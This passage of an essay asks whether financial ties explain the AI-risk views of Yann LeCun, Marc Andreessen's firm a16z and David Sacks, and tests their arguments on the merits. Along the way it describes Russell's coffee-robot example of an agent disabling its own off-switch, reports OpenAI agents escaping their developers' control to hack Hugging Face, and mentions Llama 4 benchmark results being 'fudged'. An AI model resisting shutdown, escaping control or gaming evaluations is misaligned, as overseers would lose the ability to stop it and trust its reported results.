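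Meta therefore had a clear commercial interest in what LeCun said about open models, and he promoted its releases himself. But he may have influenced the company more than it influenced him. Fast Company Middle East describes Meta's free release of Llama 2 in 2023 as an about-face by a company that had been cautious about releasing such systems. It also describes the release as a response to a "subtle challenge" from LeCun, who had suggested that large companies could release these systems but were unwilling to. If LeCun helped persuade Meta, an outsider who saw only that the two agreed could easily conclude that Meta had shaped his views.

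In July 2025 Zuckerberg took a more cautious tone, writing in a letter about what he called personal superintelligence that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, but his statements in 2026 show no sign that he began to take the concerns more seriously, as someone who took his opinions from the company might have.

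It is less clear whether LeCun is still enthusiastic about openness now that he has left Meta. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article, names his company, AMI Labs, as a leading example of secrecy among companies that build world models. The source is weak, and LeCun never argued that every company must publish everything. Still, if he kept his own company's models closed after calling for the world's AI platforms to be open, his critics could reasonably conclude that his support for openness had depended partly on Meta's business.

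### What his accusers offered as evidence

Most published accusations of motive against LeCun are about a sentence long. In 2023, for example, Fortune described his objections to licensing rules and added that it was "probably no coincidence" that Meta was firmly in the open-source camp. Fortune's evidence was that Meta had released many of its advanced models. This is true, and it shows that LeCun's opinion suited his employer.

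In October 2023, shortly before a British government summit on AI safety, LeCun joked in a post that the prime minister had caught "Existential Fatalistic Risk from AI Delusion disease (EFRAID)" (quoted in ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?*). The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for stricter control of AI, replied that he would love to hear arguments instead of acronyms. He added that the case for existential risk could not be refuted "with snark and corporate lobbying alone", according to DailyAI. It was fair to ask for arguments, but the remark about lobbying implied that LeCun was speaking for Meta, and Tegmark's post gave no evidence of that.

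Wei, Ezell and colleagues made a more careful accusation in 2024 in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of regulatory capture. They apply that term to weak rules as well as strict ones. They call the sincerity of some talk about capture "questionable", particularly when companies make accusations that "seem to serve their own interests", and they cite LeCun, Andreessen and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as examples. The only reason they give for doubting LeCun's sincerity is this apparent interest.

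The interviews by Wei and colleagues are more useful for testing LeCun's warning that big companies would obtain heavy rules to shut out smaller rivals. They conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, and in most of them the experts were more worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Most also did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The researchers approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, which removed one source of bias but also left out the people who know most about what those companies want.

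PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* covered the "complete B.S." interview under a headline saying that this was the attitude to expect "from any company with so much skin in the AI game". The article supports this mainly by noting that Meta uses AI in many ways. It also mentions a study by Apple scientists that found serious limits in how language models reason, which gives LeCun some support from outside Meta. LeCun also compared the technology unfavourably with a cat, which a company selling AI assistants would be unlikely to want from its chief scientist.

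The accusation became more specific after LeCun left Meta. In June 2026 he told CNBC that Elon Musk's company xAI was "kind of a failure" and that AI labs faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. Constantin (2026) reported this in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, under a headline describing him as "also selling the alternative". Unlike the other accusers, Constantin identifies a particular tie and explains how it rewards a particular claim. But LeCun had been dismissing language models for years before he had an alternative to sell.

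None of these accusers produced a private message in which LeCun contradicted his public views, or showed that he changed an opinion when his interests changed. They established the tie and the reward, but left readers to assume that these motivated his views.

### Critics who answered his reasoning

Other opponents said little or nothing about Meta. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun in a 2019 online discussion of the Scientific American article. LeCun argued that a robot would protect itself at people's expense only if someone gave it a drive to do so. Russell answered with a toy example of a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that would disable that person first.

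Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 and the person will switch the robot off with probability p. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button. It will therefore press the button whenever p is greater than zero, although nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish to dominate.

LeCun answered that designers would include safeguards. In the example, they could subtract a penalty c for pressing the button, so that pressing is worth 1 − c and the robot leaves the button alone as long as c is larger than p. This works in the toy problem, but a real system has many more possible actions, and the designers would have to anticipate every harmful one that could help it, or find a general way to penalise them all. Whether they can do so is a technical question that doesn't depend on who employs LeCun.

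LeCun has since weakened his own case against the coffee robot, which relied on competent designers. In Forlini's interview, he called the sandboxes in the recent incidents "horribly designed" and complained that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He regards such failures as "totally preventable", and they may be. But if leading labs still don't prevent them, the competence of designers is a weaker reason not to worry about more powerful systems.

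Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, disputed his confidence. "He doesn't know — nobody knows," Bengio told Business Insider in *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). He pointed out that LeCun himself thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a few decades. On that timescale, Bengio thought it dangerous to dismiss the threat without strong evidence that it could not happen. He also advised governments to listen to independent voices as well as technology companies, which addresses the conflict of interest without requiring anyone to decide whether LeCun is sincere.

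In October 2023 Hinton attacked the case for open models by sarcastically suggesting that people should make nuclear weapons open source too, since the good guys would always have bigger ones. LeCun does argue that good people will have more resources than bad ones and can use AI to stop its misuse. In *Geoffrey Hinton vs Yann LeCun* (2025), Hinton recalls asking him whether Zuckerberg was a good guy. LeCun said yes, and Hinton disagreed. LeCun's job does affect this argument, because the argument requires a judgment about who can be trusted with powerful AI, and he was working for Zuckerberg.

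### Applying the five questions

It is unclear whether LeCun held his view of extinction risk before he joined Facebook. The 2019 article is early compared with most of the public debate, but he had already been at the company for almost six years. His low opinion of language models, by contrast, clearly predates his founder's stake.

LeCun's opinion of extinction risk also did not change after he left Meta. That makes it harder to argue that he privately feared AI and kept quiet for his employer's sake, because he could have spoken up once he left, as Hinton did. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he did so to talk freely about the existential threat.

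Even so, LeCun's departure is a poor test of motive, because a new interest replaced the old one almost at once. If fear of AI led to strict limits on research, AMI Labs and the startups that 224 Ventures backs would suffer. He may also have kept shares in Meta. His reputation is at stake too, since he has told the public for seven years that this fear is foolish. A return to full-time teaching with no AI investments would have been a much better test. His consistency shows that he did not need Meta's salary to go on holding the view, but not what he would think if he had nothing to gain from it.

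The best evidence that Meta did not decide what LeCun said is that, as its chief scientist, he told students to work on something other than language models while the company was spending heavily on them. This cannot have helped Meta, and after Zuckerberg changed direction in 2025, it also put LeCun at odds with his own management.

LeCun's criticism of language models was only partly against Meta's interest. His claim that today's AI is dumber than a cat was awkward for a company selling AI, but it could also help Meta with regulators, since a system with such limited abilities seems to need little regulation. The criticism also promoted his own research, because his team at Meta was already working on world models, including V-JEPA, which learns about physical behaviour from video.

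He was also less forthcoming about Meta's faults while he worked there. After his departure became public, he told the Financial Times that people had "fudged" Llama 4's results on standard tests. eWEEK's *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss* presents this as a revelation about what had destroyed Zuckerberg's faith in the AI team. Meta had released Llama 4 in April 2025, and LeCun appears not to have made this claim publicly while he was employed there. He may have learned of it late, or in confidence, and few employees would announce such a thing about their own company. But his silence about a problem at Meta was never good evidence that the problem did not exist. Listeners should be similarly cautious now about what he leaves out when he discusses AMI Labs.

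Some people without LeCun's ties agree with him about language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised LeCun for years and calls him "not a savory character", but in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* he largely took LeCun's side over the break with Meta. Marcus had one large technical reservation and doubted that LeCun's new company would succeed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has strong commercial reasons to praise language models, said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. He did not go as far as LeCun, who ruled out the whole approach.

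Hinton and Bengio are the most natural comparison with LeCun on the risk of human extinction from AI. Both had spent their careers on neural networks and had as much scientific pride at stake as he did, but only they became alarmed. Neither worked for an AI company when he went public with his concerns, which fits the claim that LeCun's job at Meta influenced his views. With only three people to compare, though, temperament or politics could explain the difference just as well.

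The last question is whether anyone can check the claim. Researchers can test LeCun's claims about what language models can do, but not his forecast about catastrophe. Anyone who has to take his word about those models should give more weight to what he said in 2023 than to the same statements in 2026, when a billion dollars of other people's money depended on them.

### His own accusations of motive

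LeCun readily explains other people's opinions by their interests. In his October 2023 post to Tegmark, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking it. LeCun also wrote in the post that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research, and he later told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were doing so "inadvertently". He distinguished between opponents who stood to profit and those he thought were merely mistaken.

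Two days after the first post, LeCun wrote that at least one big technology company was releasing open models "and not lying about AI existential risk". He meant Meta, his employer. He then retreated a little. According to VentureBeat, he said that he had not used the word "lying" himself and that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried", though wrong and inclined to exaggerate.

LeCun has not always been so generous. While still at Meta, he wrote that Amodei kept building AI despite his fears either because he was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or because he had a "huge superiority complex" and believed that only he was fit to have the technology. In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", referring to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned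 with AI risk. As evidence about Amodei, he pointed out that Amodei's sister is married to a co-founder of two philanthropies aligned with the movement. On its own, this is Bulverism, because it suggests a motive for Amodei's views without showing that they are wrong.

His explanations also do not fit together very well. In 2023 he thought talk of extinction benefited the leading companies by bringing in rules that would crush their competitors. In 2026 he told Forlini that Altman and Amodei hurt the industry when they say AI could kill everyone, and he called it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine." If so, they are speaking against their commercial interest, and a listener has more reason to take them seriously. LeCun could answer that a warning may help with lobbying even if it hurts sales, but he would then have to show that the lobbying benefit is larger before treating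 the warning as self-serving.

LeCun's clearest rule is his advice of May 2026 to ignore chief executives because they have a vested interest in "propping up the power of the products they sell" (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). By the same reasoning, LeCun, as the founder of a rival company, has a vested interest in running those products down. He is executive chairman rather than chief executive, but the incentive is the same. The rule also applies when he praises his own approach. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* records his optimism that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably through designs other than today's language models. He tells people to ignore similar forecasts from Anthropic.

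LeCun came close to disclaiming his own expertise on jobs when he said in April 2026 that even AI leaders were not qualified to predict employment, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). He has told people to ask economists instead. But he also told Axios that the idea of AI eliminating 20% of jobs was "ridiculously stupid". One reason he gave was that new technologies have usually taken about 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains, a claim readers can investigate without trusting him.

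Listeners who applied his standard consistently would therefore discount much of what he says about language models and some of what he says about risk, though this would not refute any of his claims. If they took him literally and ignored everyone with a vested interest, they would exclude most of the people who have worked on the most advanced systems, including LeCun.

### A technical claim that can be tested

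LeCun argues that language models use a fixed amount of computation for every response, however difficult the question, and so cannot think at length about hard problems as people do. Digital Watch lists this as one of two fundamental limitations he sees in them. Anyone who knows how the models work can examine this argument without considering his finances.

The argument starts from the fact that a standard language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. If it has to answer immediately, it does no more calculation for a hard question than for an easy one with an answer of the same length.

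But developers now train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and each step becomes part of the text that the model uses to produce the next. A model that answers one question in 10 tokens and works through 50,000 before answering another does at least 5,000 times as much calculation on the second. It can try an approach, find an error and start again. Developers can also run many attempts at once and keep the best. LeCun's claim is therefore roughly right about a single token but wrong about a whole response from a late 2026 model.

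The results are also hard to reconcile with it. AI systems built on language models now solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, which takes long chains of reasoning. LeCun partly conceded this in Seoul, where he said that current AI only replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The concession went slightly against his interest, because his company depends on the weakness of language models.

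LeCun still has a serious argument. Mathematics and software are unusual because a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so developers can train a model on a vast number of attempts and reward the successful ones. Success at clearing a table or calming a frightened patient is harder to check, and a system that learned how the physical world behaves might do much better at such tasks. That would be a good reason to invest in AMI Labs, but it is a weaker reason to be calm about language models, because software is one of his two exceptions and OpenAI's agents didn't need to understand the physical world to break into Hugging Face.

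## Venture capitalists and their AI holdings

LeCun had one main employer for most of the years in which he argued about AI risk. A venture capitalist, by contrast, may own parts of several hundred companies, some of which compete with each other and want opposite things from government. Critics can therefore find a holding to explain almost any opinion such an investor expresses, but it is harder to work out which opinions would benefit the portfolio as a whole.

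### How a venture fund earns money

A venture capital firm collects money from pension funds, universities and other large investors, buys shares in young companies and tries to sell them at a profit within about ten years. It typically charges a yearly fee of 2% of the fund and keeps 20% of any profit, a share called carried interest.

A venture capital firm that charges a 2% annual fee on a $1 billion fund would collect $200 million over ten years, however badly the fund's companies did. It would also keep a fifth of any profit, which is called carried interest. If the companies ended up worth $5 billion, the firm would get $800 million of the $4 billion profit. If they ended up worth $500 million, it would get no carried interest, but it wouldn't have to cover its investors' losses. With a 30% chance of the first outcome and a 70% chance of the second, its expected carried interest would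 be 0.3 × $800 million, or $240 million. A new law that reduced the chance of the first outcome to 20% would lower that figure by a third, to $160 million, and leave the fees unchanged.

A successful venture fund usually makes most of its profit from a few companies that do extraordinarily well. A venture capitalist therefore stands to lose more from a rule that stops a startup from becoming enormous than from one that slightly raises every startup's costs.

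Public opinion matters to a fund even before any of its companies succeed, because the firm's management fees depend on how much money it raises. A firm that persuades pension funds that AI will transform the economy can raise a larger fund and collect more in fees. Fear of AI hurts a fund mainly when it leads to new laws or puts off customers.

These laws would not affect every AI company in the same way.

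| Change | Startup that builds on open-weight models | Laboratory that keeps its models closed |
|---|---|---|
| Officials must approve powerful models before release | Fewer free models to build on | Delays, but also fewer competitors |
| Government restricts open-weight releases | Higher costs | Less competition from free models |
| Developers are liable for harm | Depends on whether the startup counts as a developer | Higher costs |
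| One federal law replaces state laws | Lower legal costs | Lower legal costs |

### What Andreessen Horowitz owns

Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded their firm, usually called a16z, in 2009. In January 2026 the firm announced it had raised more than $15 billion for new funds. At the typical rate, those funds would bring in about $300 million a year in fees, although large firms negotiate their own terms.

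The firm has invested in AI companies that benefit from open models. It has backed Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models. It has also backed Cursor and Thinking Machines, the two startups that Sacks said had built on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

Marc Andreessen's firm, a16z, has invested in closed laboratories as well as startups that use open models. It reportedly bought shares in OpenAI in 2023 and later backed Elon Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. These holdings complicate the accusation that Andreessen defends open models for profit. If governments restricted open models, a16z's startups would pay more for AI, but its OpenAI shares might rise in value.

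Whether a16z gains overall from open models and light regulation depends on how much of each company it owns, which outsiders can't find out. The firm publishes a list of its investments, but the list leaves out companies that have not given permission for disclosure, according to the legal notice under *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). Venture firms usually own a much larger percentage of the startups they back early than of a giant like OpenAI, so a16z probably does gain overall. That is a guess about its portfolio, though, and most people who accuse Andreessen of a financial motive don't mention closed laboratories such as OpenAI.

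### The argument that AI is not alive

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) considers five risks: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that animals have a drive to survive because billions of years of evolution gave them one, whereas AI is code that people own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

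The conclusion doesn't follow. Evolution gave animals their goals, but goals may have other sources. A chess program is not alive and has no feelings about winning, yet it will take a careless opponent's queen. The opponent can predict its moves quite well by assuming that it is trying to win, without deciding whether it really wants anything. LeCun's version of the argument is more careful, because he claims only that engineers have no reason to give machines a desire to dominate.

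Christoph Janz, the investor who wrote Point Nine's reply, raised this problem with a well-known thought experiment in which people tell a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all available matter, including the people, into paperclips. The AI's goal comes entirely from its instructions. Dawson, in *Argument analysis of Andreessen’s ‘AI Will Save the World’ article*, adds that whether AI will ever come alive is debatable and doesn't directly affect whether it might kill people.

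Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that it describes AI inconsistently. Andreessen first promises every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion, but when he turns to the dangers, he calls AI mere code that cannot want anything. If such code can treat a child with compassion, it is hard to see why it could not also treat people with hostility. Jacobs still shares Andreessen's conclusion, because he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

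Andreessen's remark that people control AI is more relevant than his remark that it is not alive, because a system's goals would matter much less if people could always stop it. But he gives no argument that people will keep control, which is what the people he is answering doubt. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their developers' control and hacked Hugging Face, which shows that AI does not have to be alive to escape control.

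Andreessen also asks his opponents for a testable hypothesis and for what would prove them wrong. The request is reasonable, and they can partly meet it. Researchers can test the prediction, from Russell's coffee robot example, that an agent will sometimes interfere with attempts to switch it off if being off would stop it from finishing its task. Andreessen's own claim needs a test too. If no machine behaviour would count as having a goal, his claim is about the meaning of the word "goal" and gives no reason to think AI is safe.

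None of these replies depends on what Andreessen owns. A reader commenting at The Free Press made the paperclip objection, then added that Andreessen had an "immense conflict of interest" as an investor, so people should take the essay with "a planet-sized grain of salt". The conflict of interest adds nothing to the paperclip objection. It matters more for claims that readers have to take on trust, such as Andreessen's prediction that AI will dramatically reduce deaths in war by helping commanders make better decisions. He gives no evidence that a commander with better information would choose to kill fewer people.

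### Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen borrows his account of his opponents' motives from the economist Bruce Yandle, who pointed out in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers made money when the legal shops were closed. Yandle was explaining how such laws get passed, not judging whether the Baptists were right about drinking.

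Andreessen's version draws on Prohibition in the 1920s. The Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail but, he says, left them much bigger.

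He then writes that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives" and promises to judge both groups' arguments on their merits. This is the right rule, but he soon breaks it. After a few paragraphs on the extinction argument, he questions the believers' motives as well, which he says he would not normally do. He suggests that some of them exaggerate the danger of their work to make it seem important, and that others belong to a cult. He writes of professional AI safety researchers, "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

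If a salary is a reason to discount what safety researchers say, then Andreessen's fees and carried interest as a venture capitalist, which are probably much larger, are a reason to discount what he says. Both he and many of the researchers also give arguments. Some of his evidence about who is paid is also weak. His remark about people whose universities pay them to attack AI links to a Stanford page. Jacobs followed the link and found a project by researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported benefits of AI as well as causes for concern.

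On a podcast that a16z sponsored in July 2023, Andreessen said that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel". *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reports that an a16z spokesperson declined to say which companies he meant, and that Andreessen was on the board of Meta. OpenAI was the obvious candidate, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress that May that he welcomed regulation. a16z had reportedly just bought shares in OpenAI, so Andreessen was criticising a plan that might have made his firm money. His criticism doesn't fit the view that his holdings dictate his opinions, though a16z also owns so many startups that it wasn't clearly a statement against interest.

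Later lobbying also fits the theory poorly. By late 2025, two of the biggest AI companies, OpenAI and Google, were lobbying alongside a16z for a federal order against state AI laws, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Andreessen himself wrote that federal legislation was "essential" because fifty different sets of state rules would kill startups, so it would be hard for him to argue that a single national law is just what a cartel would like.

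In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published a manifesto with a list of enemy ideas that included "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* pointed out that his firm has a written code of ethics and that Meta employs many people to work on trust and safety. Krabbe and Walton would call this a circumstantial attack, because it alleges that Andreessen's conduct contradicts his words. It doesn't show that he wrote the manifesto for money. If anything, it suggests that he didn't mean the list literally, and Axios allowed that he probably thought these ideas were fine until people took them too far.

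### The claim that researchers had opened the black box

In 2023, a16z noted in a briefing to the US president, and later in a statement to the British Parliament, that advocates of safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of AI models. The firm claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

Researchers call a language model a black box because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose. Training adjusts them automatically until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the model's file can read every number and calculate what the model will write next. But reading the numbers doesn't show why the model gives one answer instead of another, or how it would behave in an untested situation. Interpretability researchers try to work this out by finding patterns of activity inside the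 model that correspond to recognisable ideas.

Researchers had made real progress by then. In October 2023 a team at Anthropic separated the activity of a small model into thousands of patterns, including ones for legal language and DNA sequences. That model had one layer, whereas commercial models had dozens and were vastly larger, so finding some of its patterns fell far short of explaining what a commercial model would do.

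*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, reports that interpretability researchers at leading AI companies rejected a16z's claim outright. The site accompanies a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so its publishers have their own reasons to stress how little anybody understands. But the researchers were right about the state of their field, and they were speaking against their employers' interests to the extent that those companies would benefit if customers and regulators thought their models were well understood.

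The last part of a16z's claim would have been wrong even if the first part had been true. If researchers could explain everything a model does, someone who downloaded an open-weight model could still train it further and remove its safeguards.

a16z also made some better arguments for open models to the same parliamentary inquiry. Its *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* points out that open models free academic researchers from the restrictions of commercial licences, and the false claim about black boxes doesn't weaken that point.

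The false claim a16z made to two governments bears on how far officials should trust the firm. The claim was technical, most members of Parliament could not have checked it, and it favoured the companies a16z invests in. It might have been a lie, but it could as easily have come from someone on the policy staff who had read an excited article and did not ask an expert. Either way, a listener who can't check the firm's next technical claim should estimate a higher b for the firm than before. The false claim is a better reason to discount a16z's word than any list of its investments.

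### When investors disagree

Vinod Khosla's firm invested in OpenAI in 2019. In March 2024, days after Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, Khosla and Andreessen argued on X about open-source AI. Khosla asked whether Andreessen would have made the Manhattan Project open source, and said the United States had to win a technological and economic war with China. Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open source. He also argued that if AI really were like the atomic bomb, private labs such as OpenAI had far too little security to be trusted with it.

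Khosla's and Andreessen's holdings seem to explain only part of their quarrel over open models. Khosla owned part of a closed laboratory that free models could undercut, while Andreessen backed startups that wanted free models. But a16z had also bought OpenAI shares, so Andreessen had a financial reason to take either side. Their holdings also don't help anyone decide whether open models give China an important advantage. That depends on how far behind Chinese developers are, how much they learn from American releases and how easily they could steal closed models instead.

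Janz's case shows that an AI investor need not be a risk skeptic. He agreed with everything Andreessen wrote about AI's benefits and said his firm was excited to be investing in AI, but he still thought the danger was serious. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round and has spent years warning that AI could end humanity. Investors' opinions on the risk therefore vary a good deal, even though all of them would gain from an AI boom.

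### Do optimists become investors?

Self-selection could also explain the link between investors' holdings and their optimism. Andreessen's history fits this to some extent, because he was writing cheerfully about technology long before ChatGPT raised the price of AI startups. His 2011 essay "Why Software Is Eating the World" predicted that software companies would take over much of the economy. In November 2014 he recommended an essay containing the line "We're living the dream; we just don't realize it", in a post that a16z reprinted as *We're Living the Dream* (Andreessen, 2014).

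That makes it unlikely that Andreessen's AI holdings created his optimism. But he had been a venture capitalist since 2009, and before that he made his fortune from Netscape, the web browser company. He has had a stake in technology for nearly all his adult life, so nobody can look up what he thought before he had something to gain. Neither his financial interest nor, apparently, his opinion has changed since 2023. In a conversation that a16z published in June 2026, he warned that many of the biggest obstacles to progress came from regulation, policy and infrastructure (Andreessen and Girishankar 2026).

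Even so, experiments in which people receive assets suggest that ownership can change opinions, so selection at the start doesn't rule out influence later.

Selection also operates on firms. Investors who were enthusiastic about AI early made a lot of money, raised larger funds and now have bigger audiences. Those who stayed out because they were worried have less money to spend on essays, podcasts and elections. Even if no investor changed their mind for money, the public would hear disproportionately from the optimists.

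### Investors would die too

A common defence of investors like Andreessen is that no amount of carried interest would be worth having if AI killed everyone. On this view, investors want themselves and their children to live, so they have as strong a reason as anyone to judge the risk correctly.

It is hard to believe that many AI risk skeptics secretly expect a catastrophe and deny it for the money. Suppose an investor privately believed that a company had a 50% chance of causing human extinction, and stood to make $100 million by backing it. The investment would make selfish sense only if the investor valued their own survival at less than $200 million, and most billionaires would presumably pay far more than that to stay alive.

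The defence is much weaker when the risk is small. If an investment would earn the investor $100 million but add a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction, it would be against the investor's own interest only if they valued their survival at more than $100 billion. But the investor would receive the whole gain and bear only one person's share of the loss. Even if the lives of the world's 8 billion people were valued at only $1 million each, the expected loss would be $8 trillion.

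Competition makes this worse because investors may reason that if they turn a company down, somebody else will fund it and the danger will be the same. Each investor then thinks their own investment adds almost no risk, although together they may be creating a large one.

The defence that venture capitalists also want to survive doesn't do much to rule out motivated reasoning. Many smokers want to live and have still persuaded themselves that they will be fine. Wanting to survive helps people judge a danger accurately if they get clear, early feedback, but nobody gets that about extinction.

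### Leading the Future

In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new network of political groups called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that the network planned to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians in both parties and opposing those it thought would hold the industry back. Much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

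By March 2026 Leading the Future had reported raising $50 million from Brockman, Andreessen, the investor Joe Lonsdale and others, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. By June it had spent more than $22 million on primary elections. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* puts total spending by the five AI-related super PACs then active at more than $44 million, so Leading the Future accounted for about half. Andreessen has also long sat on the board of Meta, which was backing another super PAC that planned to spend about $65 million, mainly on state races.

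On the other side, Public First, a network that favours stronger AI safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic and had spent more than $13 million by June. Its allies supported both Democrats and Republicans. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that one Public First committee spent about $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee of North Carolina in a House primary. If political spending were proof of bad faith, it would count against Anthropic as well.

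Donations on this scale show that the donors care a great deal about AI policy, but not why. A sincere optimist who thought regulation would cause deaths by delaying new medicines would give money to Leading the Future, and so would a cynic who wanted to protect a portfolio. The donations matter more for their effect on how widely an opinion spreads. Without money, neither a skeptic with a strong argument nor a worried scientist can run television advertisements in a House primary.

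### David Sacks in government

Sacks co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, whose investments include the weapons maker Anduril and the AI coding company Replit. He remained in the industry when he became the White House's AI and crypto czar. He was a special government employee, a temporary status that limits work to 130 days a year and allows outside interests.

In November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation into David Sacks's finances. It counted interests in 708 technology ventures, 449 of them in AI and 20 in cryptocurrency, according to BitDegree's *David Sacks Battles New York Times*. According to Fortune (2025), the newspaper also found that he had pushed to remove government obstacles for AI companies and made recommendations that went against national security advice.

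The count of 449 may overstate Sacks's AI holdings. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* explains that 438 of the investments were in software or hardware companies that were not necessarily AI companies but promoted themselves that way, as nearly every software startup did in 2025. The count also doesn't measure the value of the holdings, and one large stake in a chipmaker could matter more than 400 small ones in startups. Still, an official with hundreds of technology investments gains from almost anything that helps the industry as a whole, and Sacks had to advise the president on that subject.

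Ha (2025), in *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*, reports that Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said he had disproved its accusations in detail during the newspaper's five months of reporting. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025) reports that his lawyers accused the newspaper of ignoring ethics guidance. Sacks said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in technology investments, at substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his arrangements.

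He sold some important holdings, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. If they have since risen in value, government service may well have cost him money overall. But that doesn't settle whether the holdings he kept affected his advice, because they could still have given him a reason to favour particular decisions.

Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part personally and substantially in a matter that affects their own finances. The White House gave Sacks waivers that lifted this ban for his AI and crypto work. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked serious analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Sacks maintained that officials had reviewed his holdings and found no conflict. Both sides agree that he followed the rules as the White House applied them to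 him, but Clark objects that it applied them too generously. In September, Senator Warren's office (2025) also asked how many days he had worked, because exceeding the limit would have undermined the reason for treating him as a temporary employee.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that he objected to David Sacks's judgment, not his conflicts of interest. He thought Sacks cared only about the industry's growing dominance, and he wanted laboratories to pause work on superintelligence until people understood the risks. Someone who agreed with Bannon would oppose Sacks's policy even if Sacks sold all his AI holdings.

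### What Sacks says about the danger

Since leaving the czar's job, Sacks has co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which writes reports and recommendations for Trump. Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that scrutinises officials with industry connections, says that 12 of the council's 13 members are executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments.

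In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)). Two days later he blamed fears about AI on a "fear-mongering playbook" driven by advocacy campaigns and media coverage, and again said he preferred liability to new regulation (Rozen's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’* (2026)).

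He is less dismissive than these phrases suggest. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he compares fear of AI to fear of climate change and says there is very little evidence for an imminent catastrophe. But he also says he is open to evidence, and describes Anthropic's Mythos model as at the level of a cyber weapon. He thereby concedes that a private company has built something dangerous, which an opponent of regulation would not obviously volunteer.

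David Sacks's objections to particular policies can also be debated on their merits. In August 2026 he warned that voluntary safety standards could be a "Trojan horse" for a compulsory regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, and that such a regulator would put open models at a disadvantage (Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026)). Voluntary standards sometimes become compulsory, and people could check how often that has happened in other industries.

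In June he opposed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to give the government half ownership of AI companies. Nusca (2026) reports in *Fortune Tech* that he feared a state-controlled AI would have great power over information and behaviour. Investors would dislike losing half of what they own, but many people who own no shares would have the same fear.

### Why public office makes the tie matter more

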